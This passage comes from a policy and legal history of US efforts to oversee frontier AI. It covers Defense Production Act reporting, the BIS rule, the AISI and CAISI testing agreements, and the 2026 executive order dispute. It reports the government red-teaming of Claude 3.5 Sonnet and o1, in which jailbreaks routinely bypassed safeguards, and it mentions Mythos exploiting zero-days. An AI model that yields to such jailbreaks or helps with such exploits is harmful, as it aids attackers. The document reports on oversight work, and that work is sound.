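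The C-17 survey is a weaker precedent for requiring companies to report red-team results. BIS asked the aircraft's suppliers about their security spending, not about how outsiders could use the plane to cause harm. A model's ability to help an amateur make a virus isn't a sign of weak industrial capacity, so the government would have to argue that protecting critical infrastructure, which is part of national defence, requires knowing what attacks the newest models make possible.

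That argument is reasonable, but Mehra's strongest point weighs against it. The President may collect only what is necessary or appropriate to administering *the Act*, and the reports seemed more useful for designing future AI regulation than for anything officials do under it. She borrows the "nexus" test that courts apply to presidential conditions on government contracts, citing *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, an appeals court case about an order by President Clinton. Biden could have strengthened his case by saying how he would use the reports, such as to decide which security projects to fund under Title III.

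But courts usually give the government leeway on this kind of question. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand special reports from companies to check that they were obeying an earlier order. It was enough that the agency had authority to inquire, the demand was not too vague, and the information was reasonably relevant.

### A survey that never ends

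Biden's executive order required reports "on an ongoing basis". LawAI thought most of the public objections were weak, but it found this requirement unusual because earlier surveys had covered an industry at a particular time. It also noted that President George H. W. Bush, when he signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, said that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans".

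Bush's remark carries much less weight now, because Congress added the sentence on industry studies 11 years later and did not restrict those studies to wartime. The power to require "the keeping of such records" also suggests a continuing obligation. In the early 1950s, the Office of Price Stabilization collected information under section 705 while running the government's price controls, which could not be enforced with a single survey.

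But critics can also use this history. Those records served a programme that Congress had set up in the same Act, and Biden had no comparable AI programme to administer. A standing reporting duty looks more like regulation when it doesn't support another programme.

In practice the difference may not matter much, because BIS could send developers a new survey every few months, each with its own stated scope and purpose, and learn nearly as much. It would miss some training runs between surveys, and both the agency and developers would have more paperwork.

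### Major questions and *Loper Bright*

The stricter rule that three justices relied on in the 2026 tariff case was the major questions doctrine. Mehra had argued a year earlier that Biden's reporting duty might trigger it, because compliance could be costly and delay products, and because AI was plainly an actively debated political issue, with 694 bills introduced in 45 states in 2024. She had no figures for the cost, and conceded that courts had traditionally applied the doctrine to agency regulations, not executive orders. That tradition looks like less of an obstacle to her argument after the tariff case.

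Still, the duty's cost alone doesn't seem enough to make it a major question. It covered only developers planning enormous training runs and owners of enormous computing clusters, and it left them free to release what they liked. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, adds that Congress clearly meant the Act to authorise some compulsion of private companies. With the tariffs, by contrast, the government had to find a power to tax in the word "regulate".

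The critics' objection to the breadth of the claim is stronger. Chilson told the subcommittee that Biden offered no limiting principle, and Thierer agreed with Mace that a later President could use the same reasoning to demand sensitive plans from firms in any emerging technology. A court that shared this worry might allow the reports on clusters and weights but refuse to read section 705 as a general power to monitor new products.

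In June 2024, eight months after Biden signed the order, the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case about herring boats that had to pay for government observers. For 40 years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The justices ended this practice and told judges to use their own judgment about what a statute means.

After *Loper Bright*, Raimondo could no longer expect a judge to accept her view that "industry studies" include continuing reports on red-teaming just because the view was reasonable. But the justices recognised that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion on purpose, for instance by using a word like "appropriate". A judge must then decide how far the discretion extends and leave choices within it to the officials. Section 705 contains both "appropriate" and "in his discretion", so *Loper Bright* would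 have weakened the government's position less here than under many other statutes.

Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, defended Biden on different grounds. He said that Congress had passed only 31 laws in that session, half of them to name post offices, and that when one branch of government fails to act on something urgent, another must. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution likewise said that Biden had turned to the Act because Congress hadn't legislated. This convincingly explains why Biden used the Act, but the legal authority would still have to come from section 705, because Congress's failure to pass a law does not give the President the power to make one.

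### Reports as compelled speech

The First Amendment protects people from compelled speech as well as censorship, and this protection can apply to reports that only the government will read. In August 2024 a federal appeals court, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, upheld a block on a California requirement that online businesses report to the state on how their services might harm children. The judges treated the reports as compelled speech because a business had to give its opinion on a sensitive subject.

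Requiring companies to report plain facts is much safer legally. The Supreme Court has long allowed governments to require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information to their customers, and companies routinely file tax, securities and safety reports. The number of chips in a cluster, the identity of whoever holds the weights, and the result of a test showing that a model wrote working attack code are all facts of this kind. A description of the developer's safety measures involves more judgment.

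Mace asked the witnesses whether developers should have to hand over all their test results, even those about politics or religion. Biden's interim list did not require this. But his order, published in the Federal Register, defined red-teaming to include the search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", and the permanent reporting duty was to be based on guidance that the government's standards agency had not yet written. If that guidance had required developers to report on bias or disinformation, the speech objection would have been much stronger. Thierer also worried that officials would use what they learned from the reports to informally pressure companies about what their models could generate.

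No court ever ruled on whether the Defense Production Act could support the reporting duty. If one had, it would probably have upheld the required reports on clusters, training and the security of weights, where the survey precedents are closest. The requirement to report red-team results was more open to challenge, and a court might have struck down a requirement for a broad set of tests on social harms.

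Even Mehra thought courts would probably defer to a President who imposed a narrower duty, requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, because presidents have their own constitutional powers in foreign affairs. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how Biden justified the duty and how broad he made it.

### Could the Act compel tests or stop a release?

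Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute told the subcommittee that developers would have to submit to "government-run red teaming". Biden had not ordered that, and section 705 would have been a weak legal basis for it. A power to require reports covers only results that a company already has. The section's best support for a testing mandate is its power to inspect "property". An agency could argue that model weights are property and that running the model is the only useful way to inspect it. However, Congress listed the word with books, records and premises, and judges may think Congress meant things like factories.

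Title I is more forceful. An agency might place a priority order for early access to a model and then test it. Rozenshtein's analysis of a separate dispute, over the Pentagon's threat in February 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic, suggests that this could be difficult. The government's power to have its orders for existing products filled first is well established, but it's unclear whether it can make a company supply something the company doesn't normally sell. Under current regulations, a company can usually refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A model still in testing seems to be such an item.

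Blocking a release would require a more unusual use of the Act. LawAI sketched two ways the government could do it. It could give scarce chips only to developers who meet licensing conditions, or it could order developers who don't meet them to put other work ahead of their dangerous models. LawAI called this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I, and unlikely. The government has rarely used its power to allocate goods since the Korean War, and during the pandemic it mainly used priority orders to get more masks and ventilators made. A court would want clear authority from Congress before it let the President use these powers to require a licence to publish software.

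The Act may be more useful for voluntary measures, though these would depend on developers being willing to take part. Section 708 lets companies make agreements that the President approves, and they can cite that approval as a defence in antitrust suits. LawAI suggested that AI developers could use this to share information about dangerous capabilities, or even to agree on a pause. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported that Trump used the section in 2026 to bring arms manufacturers together over munitions shortages.

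### Expiry and renewal

Most of the Act is temporary. When Biden signed his order, the temporary provisions were due to expire in September 2025. Congress has since extended them through September 2026, according to Rozenshtein. A lapse is quite possible. Congress let the Act expire in 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush had to imitate parts of it with an executive order.

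The Trump administration has continued to use the Act since the September 2026 date. On 8 October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries. Two weeks later, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported on funding for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. The administration evidently thinks it still has these powers, but spending from the Act's fund does not prove that Congress renewed them.

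A lapse of the Act might not immediately end the government's power to require AI reports. Congress wrote section 705 to last while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", which would take it to September 2028 if Congress had not renewed the Act. But the Act also has a general clause on when its sections end, and a company that didn't want to report could argue that this clause applies instead.

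Some members of Congress want to change the Act as well as extend it. A proposed amendment to the annual defence bill, posted in June (House Rules Committee, 2026), would limit any control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days. That would make it even harder to use Title I to create a lasting licensing system for AI chips.

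## The unfinished reporting rule and the first government tests, 2024

President Biden had given Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo 90 days to start requiring reports from developers, too little time to write a public rule. BIS, the export-control agency in her department, instead used a mandatory survey, as it had for aircraft suppliers and other defence industries. On 26 January 2024 it sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models.

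Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said the administration had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports of "vital information, especially AI safety test results". Officials had also proposed a rule for cloud providers with foreign customers.

### Who answered the survey

The government did not name the companies that answered. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* says the Commerce Department had collected initial responses from major AI developers and compute providers by September 2024. In July 2024, Holmes filed a public records request, *AI disclosures* (2024), for any reports from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, the companies he guessed had reported. NIST replied, but the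 public page for the request shows no company's report. BIS, which ran the survey, probably would not have released any either, because section 705 of the Act makes such answers confidential.

The answers may have contained less about finished models than the White House announcement suggested. Eight months after the survey, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the order's compute thresholds for models and clusters, and that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The survey was therefore probably most useful for learning about planned training runs, large clusters and security. BIS later called it a "pilot survey".

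### The rule BIS proposed

On 11 September, BIS published a proposal in the Federal Register (2024) to replace the single survey with permanent, regular reporting. The public had until 11 October to comment.

The duty would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations set up under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centres could count as companies. Anyone in these groups would have had to notify BIS if they were doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

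- training any AI model in a run of more than 10²⁶ operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second and network links above 300 gigabits per second

BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and kept the order's lower threshold for them.

Notifications were due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days. If an answer was incomplete, the company had 14 days to resubmit it. If BIS wanted something clarified, the company had seven days to respond, though it could ask for more time. A company that stopped all such work still had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

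The questions had to cover training, model weights, security and red-teaming, the topics in Biden's order. BIS could also ask for other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. That category was very broad, and BIS also said that its questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics.

This schedule worked better for reporting plans than for reporting test results. A developer that intended to start a big training run in September would have had to report it by 15 April. But suppose a red team found in late April that a new model was good at breaking into computer networks, and the developer released it in June. The next notification was not due until 15 July, and the company would then have had 30 days to answer questions. Officials might have read about the danger in August, two months after the release. BIS could have reduced this delay by requiring a report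 before each release, but it did not propose that.

### Changes to the thresholds

Biden's order had set the network speed for a reportable cluster at 100 gigabits per second. Raising it to 300 would have excluded some clusters with slower connections.

BIS also clarified part of how to count operations. Chipmakers often advertise a higher speed that a chip reaches only when it can skip zeros in the data, a technique called sparsity. BIS told owners to ignore that figure when rating a cluster, and to count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. But it did not resolve the gap over 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

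The proposal defined training to include later stages such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use people's ratings to adjust the model. But the threshold applied to a training *run*, and BIS, like Biden, didn't say whether to add together several runs on the same model. A developer that stayed below 10²⁶ operations in each run could have argued that it had nothing to report.

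### The cost and the purpose

BIS estimated that respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If there were 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours, or two weeks of one person's work every quarter. If there were only five, each would spend 1,000 hours. Even 1,000 hours is a small burden for a company that can afford a cluster of this size, and BIS said that all the companies above the thresholds were well-resourced technology firms.

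The more serious legal objection to the reporting duty had been that Biden never explained how the reports would help officials carry out the Defense Production Act. BIS now explained that it would use the number of developers and the details of their models to decide whether the government should stimulate development. Test results and security measures would show which models were reliable enough for military suppliers to build into their products. The red-team results would help officials decide whether to invest in countering dangerous capabilities or in preventing the theft of models.

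This argument was stronger than the one Biden had made in the order. Title III of the Act funds industrial investment, so the reports would have had some connection to a decision under it. A sceptical judge might still have asked why such decisions required quarterly reports for as long as a company kept training large models.

### Comments and the end of the rule

Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official who led BIS, defended the proposal as an extension of the agency's long history of defence surveys. In BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), he said it would help the government understand "the capabilities and security of our most advanced AI systems".

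The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw the rule. It objected that AI was not an emergency, that the reporting would go on indefinitely, and that the paperwork would deter innovation and put trade secrets at risk. The first objection is weak because section 705 does not require an emergency. The cost of reporting looks too small to deter a company planning a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

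The worry about secrets is harder to dismiss. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it. Yet it proposed to receive the quarterly notifications by email, a year after hackers broke into Raimondo's email account. The detailed answers might have gone through a safer channel, but a foreign intelligence service could have learned from a notification alone which companies were about to train very large models.

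*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, still listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November. BIS had not finished it when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, a little over three months after comments closed.

The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, but BIS kept the legal power to do so. It had received its powers under the Act through Executive Order 13603 of 2012, so it could have kept surveying AI developers under section 705 if the new administration had wanted it to.

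### An institute without legal powers

While BIS was preparing to require reports from developers, the US AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department, was asking them for access to their models. The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023, two days after the President signed his order, and put it inside NIST. It could not inspect models without their developers' consent. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said it focused on advanced AI, especially frontier models, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*.

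In July 2024, the institute published its first draft guidelines for developers on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. The White House announced them on the day Apple became the sixteenth company to sign the 2023 voluntary commitments. In August, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their models before and after release. These agreements went further than Biden's order in that government staff would run their own tests instead of reading the companies' results.

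The institute had also agreed to work with its British counterpart, UK AISI, which recorded the agreement in its *Fourth progress report*. UK AISI had already hired over 30 technical researchers and brought its private set of hacking challenges to the joint tests.

### How the two institutes tested the models

The institutes first tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and then OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. In each case staff had limited time with the model and gave the developer their findings before release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The institutes tested o1 in the first three. Experts from the National Security Agency and three other agencies helped with the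 US tests of o1, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

The American testers used multiple-choice questions about practical research for biology. In most of the other capability tests, the model acted as an agent, working through a task in steps using software tools. The testers' program gave the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model proposed a command, and the program ran it in an isolated environment and included the output in the model's next prompt. This continued until the model finished or ran out of steps.

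A typical hacking challenge required the model to break into a system and find a hidden string of characters called a flag. The US institute used 40 public challenges from professional-level competitions. In the o1 test, it gave each model ten attempts at every challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The UK institute used 47 challenges, including 32 private ones whose answers a model was less likely to have seen in training. It sorted the challenges by the skill a person would need to solve them, defining an "apprentice" as someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience.

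The comparison models were earlier or rival systems, and for o1 they included the upgraded Sonnet. These were the main scores in late 2024:

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
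| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

On the test of improving machine-learning models, 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant matching the best human result.

Neither model looked like a dramatic advance in dangerous abilities. The clearest gain was o1's score on the American hacking challenges. o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of the others did. But according to the technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), no model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken even the fastest human team longer than 75 minutes. Anthropic's Mythos carried out a simulated attack far longer than these challenges in spring 2026.

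Without extra tools, both models did worse than human experts on most of the biology question sets. When given software for analysing DNA, Sonnet beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, and o1 came close. The British institute did not publish its biology results.

From a developer's point of view, the worst results were those for Sonnet's safeguards. The American institute tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. The British institute used both public and private jailbreaks and routinely got past the safeguards. Both institutes said this matched earlier research on other AI systems. Anthropic had the findings before it released the model, and neither the agreement nor the order required it to delay the release.

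### How much the scores can bear

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned in their technical report on Sonnet against taking the results as an indication of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested a narrow set of abilities for a short time, and users would have much longer to find ways of getting more out of the model. The institutes also spent far less on running the models than paying people to do the same tasks would have cost, so a determined attacker with a larger budget might have done better.

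The version of o1 the testers received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Staff adapted their software to help it recover from errors, but thought a better-adjusted version might have scored higher. This is a serious weakness in a test for dangerous abilities, because a low score can mean either that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out.

Some of the differences in the table were also small compared with the uncertainty. On the US hacking challenges, the standard error was about eight percentage points for each model. On the British apprentice-level challenges, the upgraded Sonnet scored 36% in the November report and 46% in the December one, though the released model had not changed in between. That ten-point difference is as big as Sonnet's lead over o1. The December test had only 13 challenges at that level, so one or two can move the score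 a lot.

The developers disclosed the tests publicly but gave little detail. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentioned the joint testing. OpenAI also mentioned it in its document on o1, but left out the results. The institutes published their findings four weeks after release for Sonnet and 13 days after release for o1.

In October and November, the two institutes and their counterpart in Singapore also ran standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had already made the model's weights public, so the institutes did not need the company's permission. NIST said the aim was to learn how to test jointly, not to discover anything new about the model.

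### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden made this testing a formal government task in a national security memorandum on 24 October 2024 (White House, 2024). Like an executive order, it instructed agencies and put no duty on companies. It made the AI Safety Institute the main government contact for developers on voluntary testing before and after release.

The institute had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to pursue preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The tests were to assess whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate the development of other models that could do any of these things. FedScoop pointed out that the institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could expect to complete the task.

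The instructions on classified testing were more ambitious because the institute's own tests were to be unclassified. Biden gave the National Security Agency 120 days to develop a quick way to test whether models could assist cyberattacks. The Department of Energy had the same time to try to develop a similar test for nuclear and radiological risks. It was then to complete an initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. Any agency that tested AI systems for safety had to share the results with the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed.

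This division of labour makes sense because a useful test of whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon may require secret questions and answers, and few AI developers have staff who could legally write them. But testing still depended on the developer agreeing to hand over the model, and most of the deadlines fell after Biden left office.

### Export control for model weights

On 13 January 2025, in the administration's last week, BIS issued a stronger measure, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It expanded export controls on advanced chips and, for the first time, applied them to the weights of certain AI models. BIS said in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule aimed to protect national security while advancing innovation.

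The new control covered closed-weight models (those whose weights are not published) if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies needed a licence to send these weights to many destinations. According to the law-firm memo *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, an exception covered companies headquartered in a group of allied and partner countries, as long as any ultimate parent company was also based there.

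This licensing requirement was more demanding than anything in the 2023 order, but it applied only to moving the weights. A developer could still let foreign customers use a model running on computers in the United States. It could also avoid the requirement by publishing the weights, because the rule covered only closed models. That exemption is strange for a security measure, although export law generally does not cover information that is already public.

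BIS also moved much faster than it had with the reporting rule. The Diffusion Rule took effect on the day it was announced, and 15 May 2025 was the deadline both for companies to start complying and for the public to comment, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). Export law let the government put this licensing requirement into force at once, while its proposal for quarterly reports remained unfinished. But two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration said it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and not enforce it.

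### What the government learned by each route

Mandatory reporting would let officials ask all developers, including those with no interest in cooperating, about things that no outside test can reveal, such as planned training runs. Officials could also demand the results of a developer's own red-teaming, which might be better evidence of danger than a short government test because the developer knows the model well and can spend months testing it.

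But as far as the public record shows, officials used this power on frontier developers only once, in a survey whose answers remain secret. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies answered fully or whether anyone in government acted on the answers.

The voluntary agreements produced evidence that outsiders can examine. Government staff tested two important models themselves, found weak safeguards in one, and published enough detail for critics to see the faults in their methods. They learned little that was alarming, partly because the models of 2024 were not very good at hacking. They also gained practice before models with strong hacking skills arrived.

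Only two developers had signed testing agreements by the end of 2024, and the government could not require others to do so. The published tests do not cover future training plans or the security of model weights, which were central to the survey. The government would have needed the compulsory reports as well as the tests to learn both what developers were planning and what their models could do, but after January 2025 it had only the voluntary tests.

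## Repeal and the return to voluntary testing, January 2025 to June 2026

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. He had promised to do so during his campaign, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *White House AI executive order sets its sights on free market innovation* (2025). Biden's order takes up one line in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), as the 59th of 78 measures that Trump cancelled together. Trump introduced the list with complaints about diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, and did not mention AI.

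He gave his reasons three days later, when he signed a replacement order. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), the White House said that Biden had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". It argued that the requirements would stifle private innovation and threaten the country's technological lead.

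The Trump White House's complaint describes the reporting duty poorly. Biden's order had left developers free to release what they liked, and BIS estimated that the paperwork would be light. The White House named no model that the order had delayed. Its complaint makes more sense as a worry about future regulation, since critics had long suspected that officials wanted the reports to help design it.

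The replacement order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), imposed no duties on developers. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever stood in the way of "global AI dominance", so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind it. One of the reviewers was David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as the President's special adviser for AI and crypto.

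### What one signature could undo

The effort needed to undo an executive measure depends on its legal form. Biden's measures on frontier AI took several forms, and they fared differently:

| Measure | Legal form | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to collect reports from developers and cluster owners | Executive order | Ended on 20 January |
| Quarterly reports to BIS | Proposed rule | Never took effect |
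| Licences to export the weights of some closed models | Rule in force under export law | Commerce said on 13 May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it |
| Government tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Voluntary agreements | Continued |
| Power to survey industry | Defense Production Act | Unchanged |

Biden's instruction went first because only his signature had created it. The proposed rule needed no repeal, since a proposal binds nobody.

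If BIS had finished that rule in December 2024, revoking Biden's order would not have removed it, because the rule would have rested on the Defense Production Act. BIS would have had to publish a repeal, probably after taking comments. But the duty would have lasted months rather than years, because Trump's replacement order directed agencies to grant "all available exemptions" from anything they could not rescind immediately, until they could.

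The AI Diffusion Rule, which contained the licensing requirement for model weights, outlasted Biden's order by almost four months, yet no company ever had to comply with it. Its fate shows that even a finished rule may have little effect. Promising not to enforce a rule is nearly as quick as revoking an order, and the companies that the rule would have burdened had no reason to challenge such a promise in court.

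Trump could not cancel the underlying statutes. He also kept the 2015 national emergency over malicious cyber activity, the basis for Biden's instructions on cloud providers. In March 2025 he told the Speaker of the House that it "remains in effect". A later President could therefore bring back most of Biden's reporting duties by signing a new order, if the Defense Production Act was still in force.

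The testing agreements survived because OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered for them. An administration that objected to burdens on industry had little reason to oppose them.

### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which remained inside NIST. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

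Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed that the institute would continue its core mission under a new name (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition (*Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, 2025).

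The official lists of tasks support both views. Lutnick asked for work on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He omitted malicious autonomy and automated AI development, which Biden had included in his October 2024 memorandum, although "such as" leaves room for them. He added the study of foreign AI systems, including a search for backdoors (hidden ways in), and told CAISI to guard against burdensome regulation of American technology abroad. But CAISI was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, as the institute had done.

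The AI Action Plan, which Trump announced in July 2025, gave CAISI a leading role in evaluating frontier models for national security risks. The plan also called for removing regulations that held AI back, and in December Trump signed an order against state AI laws. By then the administration held fairly consistently that the government should test powerful models, with the developers' consent, but not regulate them.

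On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. This brought the number of developers with agreements from two to five.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers be more confident that a low score means the model failed at the task rather than refused it. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed tests in classified settings.

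The public learned less than in 2024, when the institute published long technical reports on two models. NIST's announcement included no results, and CAISI deleted the details of the new agreements from its website within days, according to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026). The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, so publication depended on what officials and developers were willing to release.

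### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model it was holding back. According to the company, a user could direct Mythos to find and exploit "zero-day" flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't patched. Mythos could also chain several flaws into one attack. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that it had already found thousands of zero-days.

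Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations, including technology companies and banks, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5-Cyber, also only to selected companies and agencies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial firms.

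*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that this was awkward for the government because two companies were deciding which banks, software makers and agencies could use the strongest hacking tools available, while federal agencies rushed to get access. No federal rule had required Anthropic to warn anyone or to hold the model back. A less cautious developer could have put the same model on general sale.

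The administration was also poorly prepared. Trump had cut the funding and staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, according to Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026). The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude without restrictions. By the end of April, the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around that label and use Anthropic's new models, Axios reported.

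### The fight over the draft

Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for an executive order in late April. On 4 May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering mandatory government oversight of models before release, according to AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026). One idea was to have a working group of executives and officials design a formal review. Some officials preferred a system that would give the government first access to new models without letting it block their release.

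Kevin Hassett, who led the White House's National Economic Council, went further two days later. In an interview quoted in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), he said developers might release future models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market, so a similar rule for AI models would have been a licensing requirement. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played down the remark inside the administration.

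Görgen describes two camps. Wiles, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, saw Mythos as a national security emergency. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still co-chaired a presidential advisory council, thought the answer was to strengthen American computer systems. He argued that Chinese models would have advanced hacking skills within six months, whatever the US government asked of American companies. If he was right about the timing, that is a good reason to patch quickly. Early access to American models would help with the patching, so his forecast is not much of an argument against it.

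Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives also wrote to Trump to ask for mandatory testing of advanced models.

The White House showed industry a draft on 19 May and invited the heads of leading companies to a signing on the afternoon of 21 May. It called off the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the order.

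Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) quotes Trump telling reporters that he "really thought that could have been a blocker". He also said that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". Politico reported a different explanation, that too many chief executives had planned to send deputies to the signing ceremony.

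The most concrete objection was to the length of the review. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) supported the order but conceded that a developer who took part would release later than one who didn't. It also doubted that CAISI had enough staff, citing Neil Chilson's observation that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have had about six models under review at any one time with 90-day reviews, or about two with 30-day reviews.

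Sacks's larger worry was that a voluntary review would one day become mandatory. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that this could happen but thought dropping the order would make things worse. Without it, they predicted, officials would still get access through back channels, on terms set case by case, and would improvise something much harsher after a serious attack. Frazier had a stake in the order, since the draft resembled a plan he and Dean Ball had proposed. Still, the prediction about improvising held up well. Within weeks, the administration used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline.

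### Was the May draft mandatory?

News reports contradict one another about the draft that Trump rejected. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* described it as a "90-day mandatory" review, with formal evaluation powers and reporting requirements like Biden's. In this account, the anti-regulation camp then made it voluntary.

The text of the draft shows otherwise. Gizmodo got it from a source close to the negotiations and printed it in full in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The draft describes a "voluntary framework," has no reporting requirements for developers, and contains the same clause against mandatory licensing as the order Trump eventually signed. A summary of the draft that Axios obtained the day before the planned signing also called the framework voluntary.

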